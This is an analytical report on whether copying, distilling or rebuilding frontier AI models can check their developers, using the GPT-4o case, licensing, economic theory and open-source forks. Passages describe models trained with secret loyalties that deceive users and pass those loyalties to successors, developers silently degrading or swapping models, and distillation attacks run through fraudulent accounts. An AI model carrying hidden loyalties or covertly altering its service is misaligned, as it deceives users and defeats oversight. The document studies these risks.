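# Whether Outsiders' Ability to Copy or Rebuild Frontier AI Systems Limits the Power of Their Developers

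## What it means to copy or rebuild a frontier AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and most other people use them through those companies' websites and programming interfaces (APIs). Whoever runs such a service can raise its price, change how the model behaves, turn some users away or switch it off. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, was an early statement of the worry that anyone who holds the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service. One proposed safeguard is replication. The argument is that if outsiders can copy a model or build an equal one, a developer that abuses its position will lose its customers and its lead. Replication here means copying or rebuilding by people and organisations,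 not AI models copying themselves.

GPT-4o is a small example of this dependence. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, and many users grew fond of its warm manner. The company withdrew it in August 2025, on the day GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), a history by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that in September 2025 users noticed a different model answering some of their emotional conversations although they had selected GPT-4o. The head of ChatGPT called this a safety mechanism. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this might be 100,000 people. Petitioners disputed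 the percentage because ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not select the old model.

It is far from clear that OpenAI did anything wrong, since families had sued it over the emotional hold GPT-4o had on users. But users would have been in the same position if the company's reasons had been bad, and they began to ask what else they could run. Some asked for the model itself. One campaigner's proposal of October 2026 asked OpenAI to hand over only the trained model and keep its data, methods and tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that others tried to train their own version on the original, which OpenAI still offered through its API. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* promised a guide to a substitute built on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign by October. By then, 量子位 reported, the main petition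 to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, and a February petition to release its weights for non-commercial research had 472. The gap may mean that most users wanted a service and had little use for the weights.

### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the work of building an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network (many layers of simple connected units) processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs, which give it much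 of its manner and many of its safeguards. They then connect the model to other software, such as filters, web search and a chat window. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it. Finally, the developer runs the system for users on its own or rented computers, monitors how people use it and keeps updating it.

The weights matter most for copying a model. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. The weights alone are not enough to repeat the training, which also takes the data and the code. What outsiders can do therefore depends heavily on how much a developer publishes.

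| What an outsider can obtain | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Full training code | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Hardware to run it | The developer supplies it | The outsider buys or rents it | The outsider buys or rents it |

People often call the whole middle column "open source", which is misleading. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases with weights, data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, and classes the best-known downloadable families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM) as open weights. Some releases, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, fall in between because they come with much but not all of their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen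 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Fork, distillation and rebuild

A fork is a separately controlled version made from someone else's published code or weights. To fork a model, the forker needs the weights, a licence that allows the intended use, and the hardware and staff to run and adapt it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor and limit use, revoke access, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly notes that a closed developer can patch or withdraw a hazardous model, while open weights spread irreversibly. Both papers treat this loss of control as a problem, which it is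 when the downloader is a criminal. But for a customer who fears the developer, it is the reason to want a copy, because the developer cannot weaken it, censor it or take it away.

The publisher keeps some legal control over the model. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, modify and sell the model almost freely, but Lambert describes others that impose conditions. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from companies that run the model as a service once they pass $20 million. Meta's licences for Llama and Muse forbid certain uses, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely. Courts have not yet tested much of this.

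A fork also brings no right to the next version, which the publisher may keep closed or release under new terms. Zhipu, the Chinese company also called Z.AI, put GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026. GLM-5.3 followed two months later with a licence that requires a security review of users above a $10 billion threshold. Anyone who had GLM-5.2 could keep using it under the MIT licence.

Someone who forks a model also cannot simply continue its development from where the publisher stopped. Voss argues in a blog post that forking software meant having both the right and the ability to take a system apart and rebuild it, and that model publishers occasionally grant the right but almost never provide the ability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that weights alone do not allow anyone to reproduce the training from end to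 end, even though some of them work for Z.AI and so have an interest in open weights. According to an essay in Lawfare, development costs and the small number of companies involved also weaken the comparison with open-source software. Voss's standard is strict, however. An outsider with the weights can still retrain a model for new purposes, which is enough for many customers for some time.

Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It works on closed models because it needs only their answers. Developers often use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Bengio and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs from R1, its reasoning model. That sum leaves out the cost of pre-training V3, which matters because distillation improves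 a student that somebody has already paid to pre-train.

Rivals can also distill a model without its developer's permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in violation of its terms of service. A closed developer can ban accounts, refuse suspicious requests and hide the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which distillers value most. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated, on early evidence,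 a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest.

That is a large cut, but a determined distiller has other ways to get a model's outputs. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes distillers buying conversations from third parties, which the developer has trouble detecting. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes requests that Chinese companies send through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies. It also recommends countermeasures, so a distiller of an American model now faces opposition from the American government as well as the developer. The 71.8% score shows that summaries can still be used to train a fairly strong student, although how much of that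 score came from Claude depends on what the student could do before.

Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. GPT-4o remained available through the API for a while after it left ChatGPT, though OpenAI was due to retire the earliest API version on 23 October 2026. Once a developer has switched a model off everywhere, outsiders can train only on conversations that someone saved. Outsiders who wait until a developer abuses its power before they start distilling may therefore be too late.

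A rebuild is a comparable model trained from scratch, without the original's weights or outputs. The original developer can do little to block one directly, beyond keeping its methods secret and its staff loyal. The obstacles are the money, chips, data and skilled people required. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out nearly every customer and most governments. A rebuild also never produces the same model, which wouldn't matter to a company that needs working code but would have mattered to someone who missed GPT-4o's way of talking.

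### Where a fork can reach

Nobody can fork a closed model without stealing its weights, and this limits the safeguard more than anything else does. The threat of a fork directly affects only developers who publish their weights, and they have already given up most of the control that people fear. Closed developers face distillation, rebuilds and existing rival models. In a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, so outsiders could fork only models ranked fifth or lower.

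Open-weight models can still put indirect pressure on closed developers, because a customer who dislikes a closed service can switch to an open-weight model, or to a company that hosts one, without anyone having copied the closed model. Ramakrishnan (2026) bases the case for open weights on this in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, arguing that open models can hold down prices and limit what a provider can dictate without beating the frontier companies, as long as they give buyers "a credible right to exit". "Exit" is the economist Albert Hirschman's term for leaving a failing organisation instead of complaining to it. The argument depends mostly on whether buyers' threat to leave is credible.

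### Credible and independent

Replication is a credible threat when a developer has reason to believe that someone could and would carry it out soon enough to matter. Any of these conditions can fail. A customer may have the weights but lack the hardware to run them, or have both but hold a licence that forbids the use. A company able to spend hundreds of millions on a rebuild may see no profit in it. A replica that arrives after a year can threaten a developer that overcharges for a decade, but it can't help a customer who is cut off next week. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones, which is soon enough to discourage long-term overcharging but too late to help with a sudden cut-off. The developer must also know about the threat for it to have any effect. The efforts to save GPT-4o fell short on almost all of these conditions. Its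 users had no weights and no large budget, and they made up only 0.1% of the daily total, so they had little influence on OpenAI's decisions.

A replica is independent when neither the original developer nor anyone who controls that developer, such as a government, can alter it, withdraw it or veto its use. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. A customer abroad who had kept another American company's closed model in reserve would have been independent of Anthropic, but the same government could still have cut off access. Having weights on their own machines would have protected the customer much better, although they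 would have had to settle for a different model.

Independence also comes in degrees. A company that distils each new Claude model into its own depends on Anthropic for its next improvement, even if its current model runs without any help. A distilled copy may also inherit hidden faults from the original. A customer who uses an open-weight model on someone else's servers depends on the host, though another host can usually offer the same model.

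### The abuses at issue

The safeguard has to work against different kinds of conduct. The most ordinary is overcharging. Another is hidden degradation, where a developer secretly gives customers a weaker model than the one they chose, or a different one; some users saw the unannounced switching of GPT-4o conversations that way. A developer may also censor lawful subjects by making its model refuse to discuss them or slant its answers, or it may cut off a customer, a group or a whole country. In capture, a faction, an owner or a government gains control of the developer and uses the service for its own ends. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to favour a particular person or group without users' knowledge. The most extreme conduct is the seizure of political power, by the developer or by a faction it helps.

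Customers notice a price rise or a cut-off at once and can leave if they have an alternative. But they may never notice that a model is slightly worse or has a secret loyalty, and they will not leave over something they have not noticed. A seizure of power is even harder to deter with the threat of losing customers, because a developer could attempt it with a model it has never released. The model would have no customers who could leave, and outsiders could not distill it without access to its outputs. Replication could matter in that case only if other people already had models strong enough to help them resist.

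## What economic and political theory predicts

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things, which he called voice. He argued that economists had studied only exit and political scientists only voice, though almost any customer, employee or citizen could do either. Loyalty was his term for the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain even when leaving would be easy.

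As a safeguard, replication relies on exit, meaning users' ability to leave for another system. Hirschman thought his fellow economists relied on exit too much. Milton Friedman, for example, favoured school vouchers because parents could express their views of a school by moving their children out of it, and Hirschman pointed out that they could also just say what they thought. An organisation learns little from exit. A developer that loses 5% of its subscribers in a month knows that something is wrong but has to guess what, whereas users who complain usually give a reason.

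Exit can also weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. They would also have complained hardest and known exactly what had gone wrong. Officials whose budget does not depend on those pupils may welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman concluded that in such cases a monopoly that nobody can leave may work better than one that the most demanding people can leave.

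Something similar could happen with AI. Customers with engineers who can run an open-weight model are the most able to leave a closed service and the most likely to notice when it gets worse. In 2026 Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) that many researchers objected and the company reversed course. If those researchers had already moved to open-weight models, fewer of them would have had a reason to object.

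Clark, Golder and Golder concluded from a formal model in 2017 that complaints have power only when the person complaining can leave and the organisation needs them to stay. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have taken its money abroad. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o fits this conclusion fairly well. The company gave way to protests against withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025, but not in 2026, when few users still chose it.

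But this model assumes that people have already organised, and they may organise most readily when they cannot leave. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, predicted that customers would complain more in concentrated markets. They tested this on tweets to major US airlines and found that people tweeted more when quality fell, especially where one airline ran a large share of flights.

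Hirschman worried most about markets between monopoly and full competition. If three car makers all sell unsafe cars, unhappy customers move from one to another, and none of the firms has much reason to improve. The market for frontier models has a handful of companies and looks more like this middle case than like either extreme.

### How much abuse a user will tolerate

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how exit limits a developer. Let *g* be how much more a user's present service is worth each month than the best alternative, after subtracting the price of each. Let *s* be the cost of switching, spread over the months for which the user expects to benefit. Suppose the developer starts to abuse its position, reducing the net value of its service to the user by *a* each month, for example by raising the price or refusing to discuss certain subjects. The user loses *a* by staying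 and *g* + *s* by leaving, so the user stays as long as *a* is no greater than *g* + *s*.

If a developer's system is worth $30 a month more to a user than the best alternative, and switching costs $120 once, or $10 a month spread over a year, the developer can impose up to $40 a month of abuse before the user would gain by leaving. If the gap in value doubles to $60, that limit rises to $70.

| Situation | Gap (g) | Switching cost (s) | Most abuse the user tolerates |
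|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| The gap doubles | $60 | $10 | $70 |
| Switching becomes free | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| The alternative catches up completely | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| The user expects the abuse to last only three months | $30 | $40 | $70 |

Easier switching helps only a little here, because most of the user's dependence comes from the gap. The last row shows that users may put up with a short spell of abuse that they would not accept for a year, because they would have only three months to recover the same $120. The model assumes that users know how much the abuse costs them, so it does not cover hidden degradation.

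Users also differ in how much a restriction affects them. A refusal to discuss a banned subject might cost a journalist $80 a month and a programmer nothing. If each will accept a loss of up to $40 a month before leaving, the journalist leaves and the programmer stays. This matches Hirschman's example of a school, where the parents who care most about quality leave first.

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, by Gehlbach, adds voice to a model of this kind. Exit and voice are both costly. An organisation's leaders can prevent exit by choosing a suitable policy, and voice wins members a share of the surplus from avoiding it. In a variation on the earlier illustration, suppose that complaining takes a user time and effort worth $10 a month and halves the abuse. When g + s is $22, the user complains, because $11 of abuse plus $10 of effort is less than $22 of abuse. Then a better alternative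 appears and g + s falls to $18. Complaining would now save only $9, so the user keeps quiet and the developer can impose the full $18. Abuse has risen from $11 to $18 because leaving became more attractive. The user is still $3 better off, because they no longer spend effort on complaints, but anyone else harmed by the abuse is worse off. Abuse drops below its original level only when g + s falls below $11.

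### When the threat of a newcomer is enough

The gap depends on whether anyone will supply a close substitute. According to the theory of contestable markets, the substitute need not exist yet, because the threat of a newcomer can restrain even a monopolist. Baumol developed the theory with John Panzar and Robert Willig and summarised it in *Contestable Markets* (1982). The theory's conditions are demanding. A newcomer must have no disadvantage in its methods or in how buyers see its product, and it must be able to recover its entry costs when it leaves. It must also be able to enter and collect its profit before the incumbent changes its prices, which Baumol called "hit-and-run entry".

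When these conditions hold, a monopolist cannot earn more than a normal profit. If it overcharges, a newcomer can make the same product at the same cost, charge slightly less, and leave with the profits once prices fall. A wasteful monopolist attracts newcomers in the same way. With two or more sellers, the price must fall to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Baumol thought real markets were rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and offered the theory mainly as a benchmark.

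Hosting an open-weight model comes fairly close to it. Every host can download the same file, so their products are nearly identical, and customers can compare answers from several hosts to see whether one has tampered with the model. A host can rent chips by the hour and stop when business is bad. Customers can often switch by changing a few lines in their software. But hosts cannot recover the money they spend on engineering and on winning customers' trust, and an established host can cut its price in minutes. A licence such as Kimi K3's can also make it harder for new hosts to enter. Even so, a host that overcharges has little protection from competitors.

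Konwinski puts the full cost of each new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and most of that can't be recovered once training ends. A company can resell its chips, but not the months of processing it has already done on them. It still owns the weights, but they lose much of their value when a better model appears. Training also takes long enough for the incumbent to cut its prices or release its next model before the newcomer has anything to sell.

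Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, showed that even a small sunk cost, meaning money a firm cannot recover, can undo Baumol's result. Suppose that a newcomer must sink some money to enter, and that the two firms then start a price war in which each only just covers its running costs. The newcomer would never recover its entry cost. It foresees this and stays out, so the incumbent goes on charging the full monopoly price. Even if a frontier developer earned $2 billion a year above its running costs and an equal model cost only $1 billion to build, a company that expected such a price war would not build one. Stiglitz thought the problem was worst in industries with rapid technological change, because spending on research is mostly sunk.

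Taken literally, this argument predicts a single frontier developer, but there are several. One reason is that models differ in their strengths, so a new one does not push every price down to running costs. Another is that companies seldom spend billions just to match the current leader. They hope to overtake it and earn a leader's profits for a while, and Stiglitz himself described firms competing so hard to be first that they use up most of the gains. Companies therefore do rebuild frontier systems, but their investors want profit and have no particular interest in restraining an abusive incumbent. Investors may back a rival when a developer overcharges, since high prices show how much customers will pay, but they may not when it censors an unpopular group, because there is little money in serving that group.

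### Who pays for a rebuild

Users could finance a rebuild themselves, but they face a free-rider problem. Suppose that ten million users each lose $10 a month to an abusive developer, for a total of $100 million a month. A $1 billion rebuild would cost each user $100 and repay them in ten months. But users who paid nothing would benefit from the new model as much as those who paid, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

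A government or a very large company might benefit enough to pay the full cost of copying or rebuilding a frontier system by itself. Its citizens or customers would then have a second model, but they would also have to worry about the power of that model's owner.

An investor cannot easily collect the money from users afterwards either. In Stiglitz's model, the newcomer drives down the price, which benefits consumers, so entry that is good for society may still lose money for the entrant. Stiglitz considered a government subsidy for the newcomer, or a minimum price set by the government slightly above running costs, which would let both firms recover what they had spent. He was not convinced that either was generally wise, partly because every would-be entrant would claim to deserve the help.

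Publishing the weights makes it even harder for the builder to recover the cost of training. If hosting is nearly contestable, hosts will compete until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, leaving nothing for the builder. This may be one reason Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to reach an agreement with it. Such a licence works a little like Stiglitz's minimum price, in that it lets the builder recover some of its costs but also makes the model harder to fork. A company that publishes weights without such conditions must have another aim, such as winning customers for its other services or hurting a closed rival.

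### People who have nothing to leave

Exit protects customers who can switch to another developer, but it does much less for third parties. If a police force uses a model to watch a city's residents, the police may be satisfied with the service, and the residents can't switch because they aren't the customers. In the most serious case, a seizure of power, nearly everyone affected is a third party.

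Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes in detail how AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and political strategy could enable a coup. They describe three dangers, which they call singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access. They think a single leading AI project would be much more dangerous than several, but that a serious risk would remain even with several equally capable companies. A rival model would affect each danger to a different degree.

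Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A head of state who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed one person would not face that risk. A rival model would do little to prevent this, because the head of state is the customer and wants the loyalty. Forethought recommends that developers write limits on use into their contracts with governments, which a government cannot then change by itself. Replication could even increase the danger, because a government that can fork an open-weight model and train it to obey does not need the contract. Buying robots from three suppliers does not help either if all of them take orders from the same president. Forethought therefore also recommends that armies divide command, so that no one person directs enough AI systems to stage a coup.

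**Secret loyalties.** A company's chief executive might have its AI systems trained to appear obedient to everyone while secretly serving the executive. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, including ones that an army later buys. Rival models could help detect this. Forethought suggests that systems from several projects could monitor one another in high-stakes settings, and that auditors need AI about as capable as the system they are examining. Auditors also need access to the suspect model's internals and training data, which its developer may refuse to give, and someone has to put the rival model to work before any coup begins. The rival must also have separate origins. If several arms makers all use one project's AI to design their weapons, that project could corrupt all of the weapons. A fork of a compromised model may be compromised too, so a rebuilt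 system is a safer monitor than a copy.

A small group might have exclusive access to AI far stronger than everyone else's and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or outmanoeuvre its opponents. Replication addresses this danger most directly. Forethought thinks a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because different groups could keep each other in check.

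But outsiders would need to have those capabilities at the time. Forethought expects the number of frontier projects to shrink as costs rise, and points out that developers use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a delay of a few months could leave outsiders with enormously less capable systems. Senior people at a developer might also keep the best systems from their own staff, and outsiders may not even know these systems exist.

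An outsider's power also depends on hardware. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. An outsider with the same weights and a thousandth of the computing power could run only about a thousandth as many copies. That might be enough to check a suspicious piece of software, but it would be too few to keep up with the company in a race to design weapons.

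Forethought argues that wider access to AI lowers the risk of a coup but can help terrorists and hostile states, so it does not recommend that developers publish everything. It proposes sharing political and strategic abilities widely, giving hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and keeping military research under the supervision of several government bodies.

### Concentration, infrastructure and races

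Konwinski shares this worry, but his argument is more ordinary. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he understands why this leads others to favour restricting access. But he objects that the restrictions let a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier and what they may study, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". He does not accuse the people who run these companies of bad faith, but he thinks a society should not have to depend on their good intentions. In his view, Anthropic's mistake over degraded answers was to assume that the decision belonged to the company.

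Konwinski also argues that broad access makes AI safer. He says aviation and medicine improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions, and AI researchers can do this only if they can study the best systems. He compares AI to the internet, which telecoms and computing companies had strong incentives to close, but which people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed so that anyone could build on it without permission. The comparison is weaker on cost, because training a frontier model costs far more than writing software that follows an open protocol. To address this, Konwinski proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons, though he concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would therefore narrow the gap in the g + s model without closing it.

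Chatham House, a London policy institute, published a similar argument in 2024. It called the decentralisation of AI a policy goal in its own right, comparable to competition law, and saw open-source AI as a way to achieve it. It admitted that building new models is prohibitively expensive, but thought smaller companies could build businesses by adapting existing ones.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disagreed with this line of argument in *Nature* in 2024. They accepted that open AI lets people inspect, reuse and extend models, but found that openness alone leaves power in the industry concentrated. A model also depends on data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power, and a few large companies control much of this whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Chatham House treats Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch, free software for building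 AI models, as examples of openness, but Widder, Whittaker and West saw such frameworks as a way for their owners to shape how everyone else builds AI.

A fork does not change who owns the chips and data centres, but it can still be worth having because the customer then depends on the hardware supplier instead of the model's publisher. This is an improvement if there are many suppliers with no stake in the model's output. The improvement is much smaller if the supplier is also a frontier developer, as Google is, or if one government can give orders to all the suppliers.

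In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because more people could use the technology and a small group would find it harder to monopolise the benefits. Chatham House cites him for this. But he also argued that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten the race to build advanced AI. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but one with only a month's lead can't. He thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was much less risky.

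The g + s model has the same difficulty. A developer can use a $40 margin to overcharge its users or to impose precautions they find annoying, such as slower releases and refusals of risky requests. Users can leave over the precautions as easily as over the overcharging. If safeguards cost a user $15 a month and g + s falls to $10, the careful developer loses that user to a less careful one, unless the law holds both to the same standard.

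How much outsiders pressure the leading developer to hurry depends on who is closest behind it. If another closed company is one month behind, an open-weight model four months behind adds little pressure. The open-weight model matters more if the closed companies agree to slow down together, because it would then be the one catching up.

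## What happened when open-source software was forked

An open-source licence lets anyone copy a program's code, change it and publish the result as a separate version, called a fork. Programmers have been doing this for more than thirty years, so there is a long record of what owners and users do when anyone can copy a product and develop it independently. The original owner keeps the name, the website and usually most of the staff, while the fork has to attract its own developers and users.

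### Studies of many forks

In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (2012), Robles and González-Barahona tried to list every significant fork in the history of free software. They counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, a copy of the original's code, its own website and tools, and a developer community separate from the original's. They relied on the English Wikipedia to judge significance, going through some 1,500 of its pages to find 235 candidates, of which they kept 220. They dropped Wireshark, for example, because its developers had just renamed the project over a trademark problem.

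The study found just 13 forks from before 1998 and about 20 a year from 2003 on, although the number of free software projects was growing much faster than the number of forks. The most common motive was technical, such as a feature that the main developers refused to add, and it accounted for 60 forks. Another 29 forks arose because people wanted the community to have more say, and 24 arose from legal issues such as disagreements over licences. Forks over governance or law, which come closest to an escape from a bad owner, make up about a quarter of the total.

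The original and the fork both survived in 95 cases. The original died in 65, but in 44 of those its owner had already abandoned it or seemed about to. Excluding those 44, the original died in 21 cases and the fork in 30, so forks of active projects did nearly as well as the originals. These figures probably overstate how well forks do, because a fork that collapsed within weeks would rarely be mentioned on Wikipedia.

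Counting forks also misses any effect of the threat alone. Nyman and Lindman (2013), in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, argued that the possibility of a fork restrains whoever runs a project. A company that sells closed software can push customers into buying a new version by ending support for the old one. If the code is open, somebody else can keep the old version working, so the company gains little by ending support.

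They thought the right to fork also protects a community from a new owner. When Oracle moved to buy Sun Microsystems, which owned the MySQL database, MySQL's original developer started a fork called MariaDB. In 2010, long-standing contributors to OpenOffice, another Sun product, left to start the LibreOffice fork. Oracle gave OpenOffice to a non-profit foundation the next year.

Nyman and Lindman's evidence is a handful of examples. Much better evidence would be hard to find, because when the threat of a fork works, there is no fork to study. They also pointed out that a forker who competes for a successful product's customers has the same code but not the trademark, the reputation or the existing users.

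### Owners who changed the licence

Since 2018, several companies have replaced the open licences on their software with more restrictive ones. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) counted about 18 such projects. The owners usually complained that cloud companies such as Amazon were selling the software as a service and contributing too little to it. The new licences still let people read the code but restrict those who compete with the owner. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) found that owners used accusations of freeriding to justify changing the rules on their own, so it is debatable which side was abusing the other.

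An owner can restrict only new versions in this way. The last open version stays open, and a fork starts from it. Here is what happened to four of the projects.

| | Elasticsearch | Redis | Terraform | MongoDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Searching text and logs | Very fast data storage | Setting up cloud infrastructure | General database |
| Owner | Elastic | Redis | HashiCorp | MongoDB |
| Licence change | February 2021 | March 2024 | August 2023 | October 2018 |
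| Fork | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Valkey, March 2024 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | None comparable |
| Main backers of the fork | Amazon | Amazon, Google, Ericsson, Huawei, Tencent and others | Spacelift, Env0, Scalr | None |
| Open licence restored | August 2024 | May 2025 | Not by March 2026 | Not by March 2026 |

All three forks had financial backers who stood to lose business. Amazon sold Elasticsearch to its cloud customers and had published its own free distribution since 2019. In *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, wrote that before it offers a service based on an open-source project, it makes sure it could maintain the software by itself. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr sell services built on Terraform. Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine steering committee members from eight companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle and Alibaba.

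Redis had a second fork, Redict, which the programmer Drew DeVault led without backers as large as Valkey's. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reports that Redict closed in November 2026 because it had not built a community that could sustain it. Krčmář's *Redict končí, jeho autor doporučuje přejít na Valkey* reports that DeVault now recommends Valkey.

**How fast developers moved.** The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the fork Valkey eight days after Redis changed its licence. In the year before the change, twelve outsiders made 54% of all commits (recorded changes to the code) in Redis, nearly twice the share made by the company's regular contributors. But the company's staff wrote more lines of code. Foster found that no outsider made five or more commits to Redis in the six months after the change. Valkey had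 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis before.

Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost no outside developers to lose. Elastic's employees wrote about 95% of the new code in Elasticsearch before and after the license change. None of OpenTofu's 31 main contributors in its first year had ever contributed to Terraform, so they had to learn the code as they went. Earlier successful forks, such as LibreOffice, had usually come from people already inside the project, but OpenTofu shows that well-funded outsiders can also create a successful fork.

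Amazon needed about six months from Elastic's announcement to produce a replacement that customers could rely on. AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch* describes the code AWS published in April 2021 as unfit for production, and mentions the substantial work of removing Elastic's commercial features and branding. *OpenSearch 1.0 launches* announced the release of the first production version in July. The wait did users little harm, because they could keep running the last open version of Elasticsearch.

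There is less evidence on how fast users moved. The developers of SkyWalking, a monitoring tool that stores its data in Elasticsearch, could not upgrade because Elasticsearch's new licence conflicted with their own. They supported OpenSearch within a month of its launch, according to Apache SkyWalking's *OpenSearch, a new storage option to avoid ElasticSearch's SSPL* (2021). Large organisations can take much longer. The US government's hosting platform, Cloud.gov, has given its customers until 15 January 2027, almost three years after the fork, to move from Redis to Valkey, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026).

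Techzine's *OpenSearch doubles downloads as open source alternative to Elasticsearch* reports the foundation's figures, which show that OpenSearch had 700 million downloads when Amazon donated it in September 2024 and later reached 1.4 billion. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) used bookmarks and copies on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough measure of use. By that measure, people use both the originals and the forks, but the originals have lost some ground, especially to Valkey and OpenTofu.

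Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of OpenSearch's new code in the first year and still wrote 63% in the year before Amazon gave the project to the Linux Foundation. Users who left Elastic in 2021 had therefore moved from one controlling company to a much bigger one, although this time the licence allowed them to leave again.

### Did the forks change the owners' minds?

Elastic and Redis both eventually restored an open licence by adding the AGPL, which allows anyone to sell the software as a service but requires them to publish their changes. The forks may have prompted this, but the owners give other reasons.

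Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote in 2024 that the company had changed the licence knowing that a fork would follow. He said this was painful but worked, because Amazon now put its effort into a product with a different name and customers were less confused. He denied that Elastic was backtracking. According to Elastic's *Shay Banon* page, Elastic and Amazon had also settled a trademark lawsuit, after which Elastic's own service was the only one on Amazon's cloud called Elasticsearch. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said in 2025 that his company's licence change had also achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt Redis's relationship with its community.

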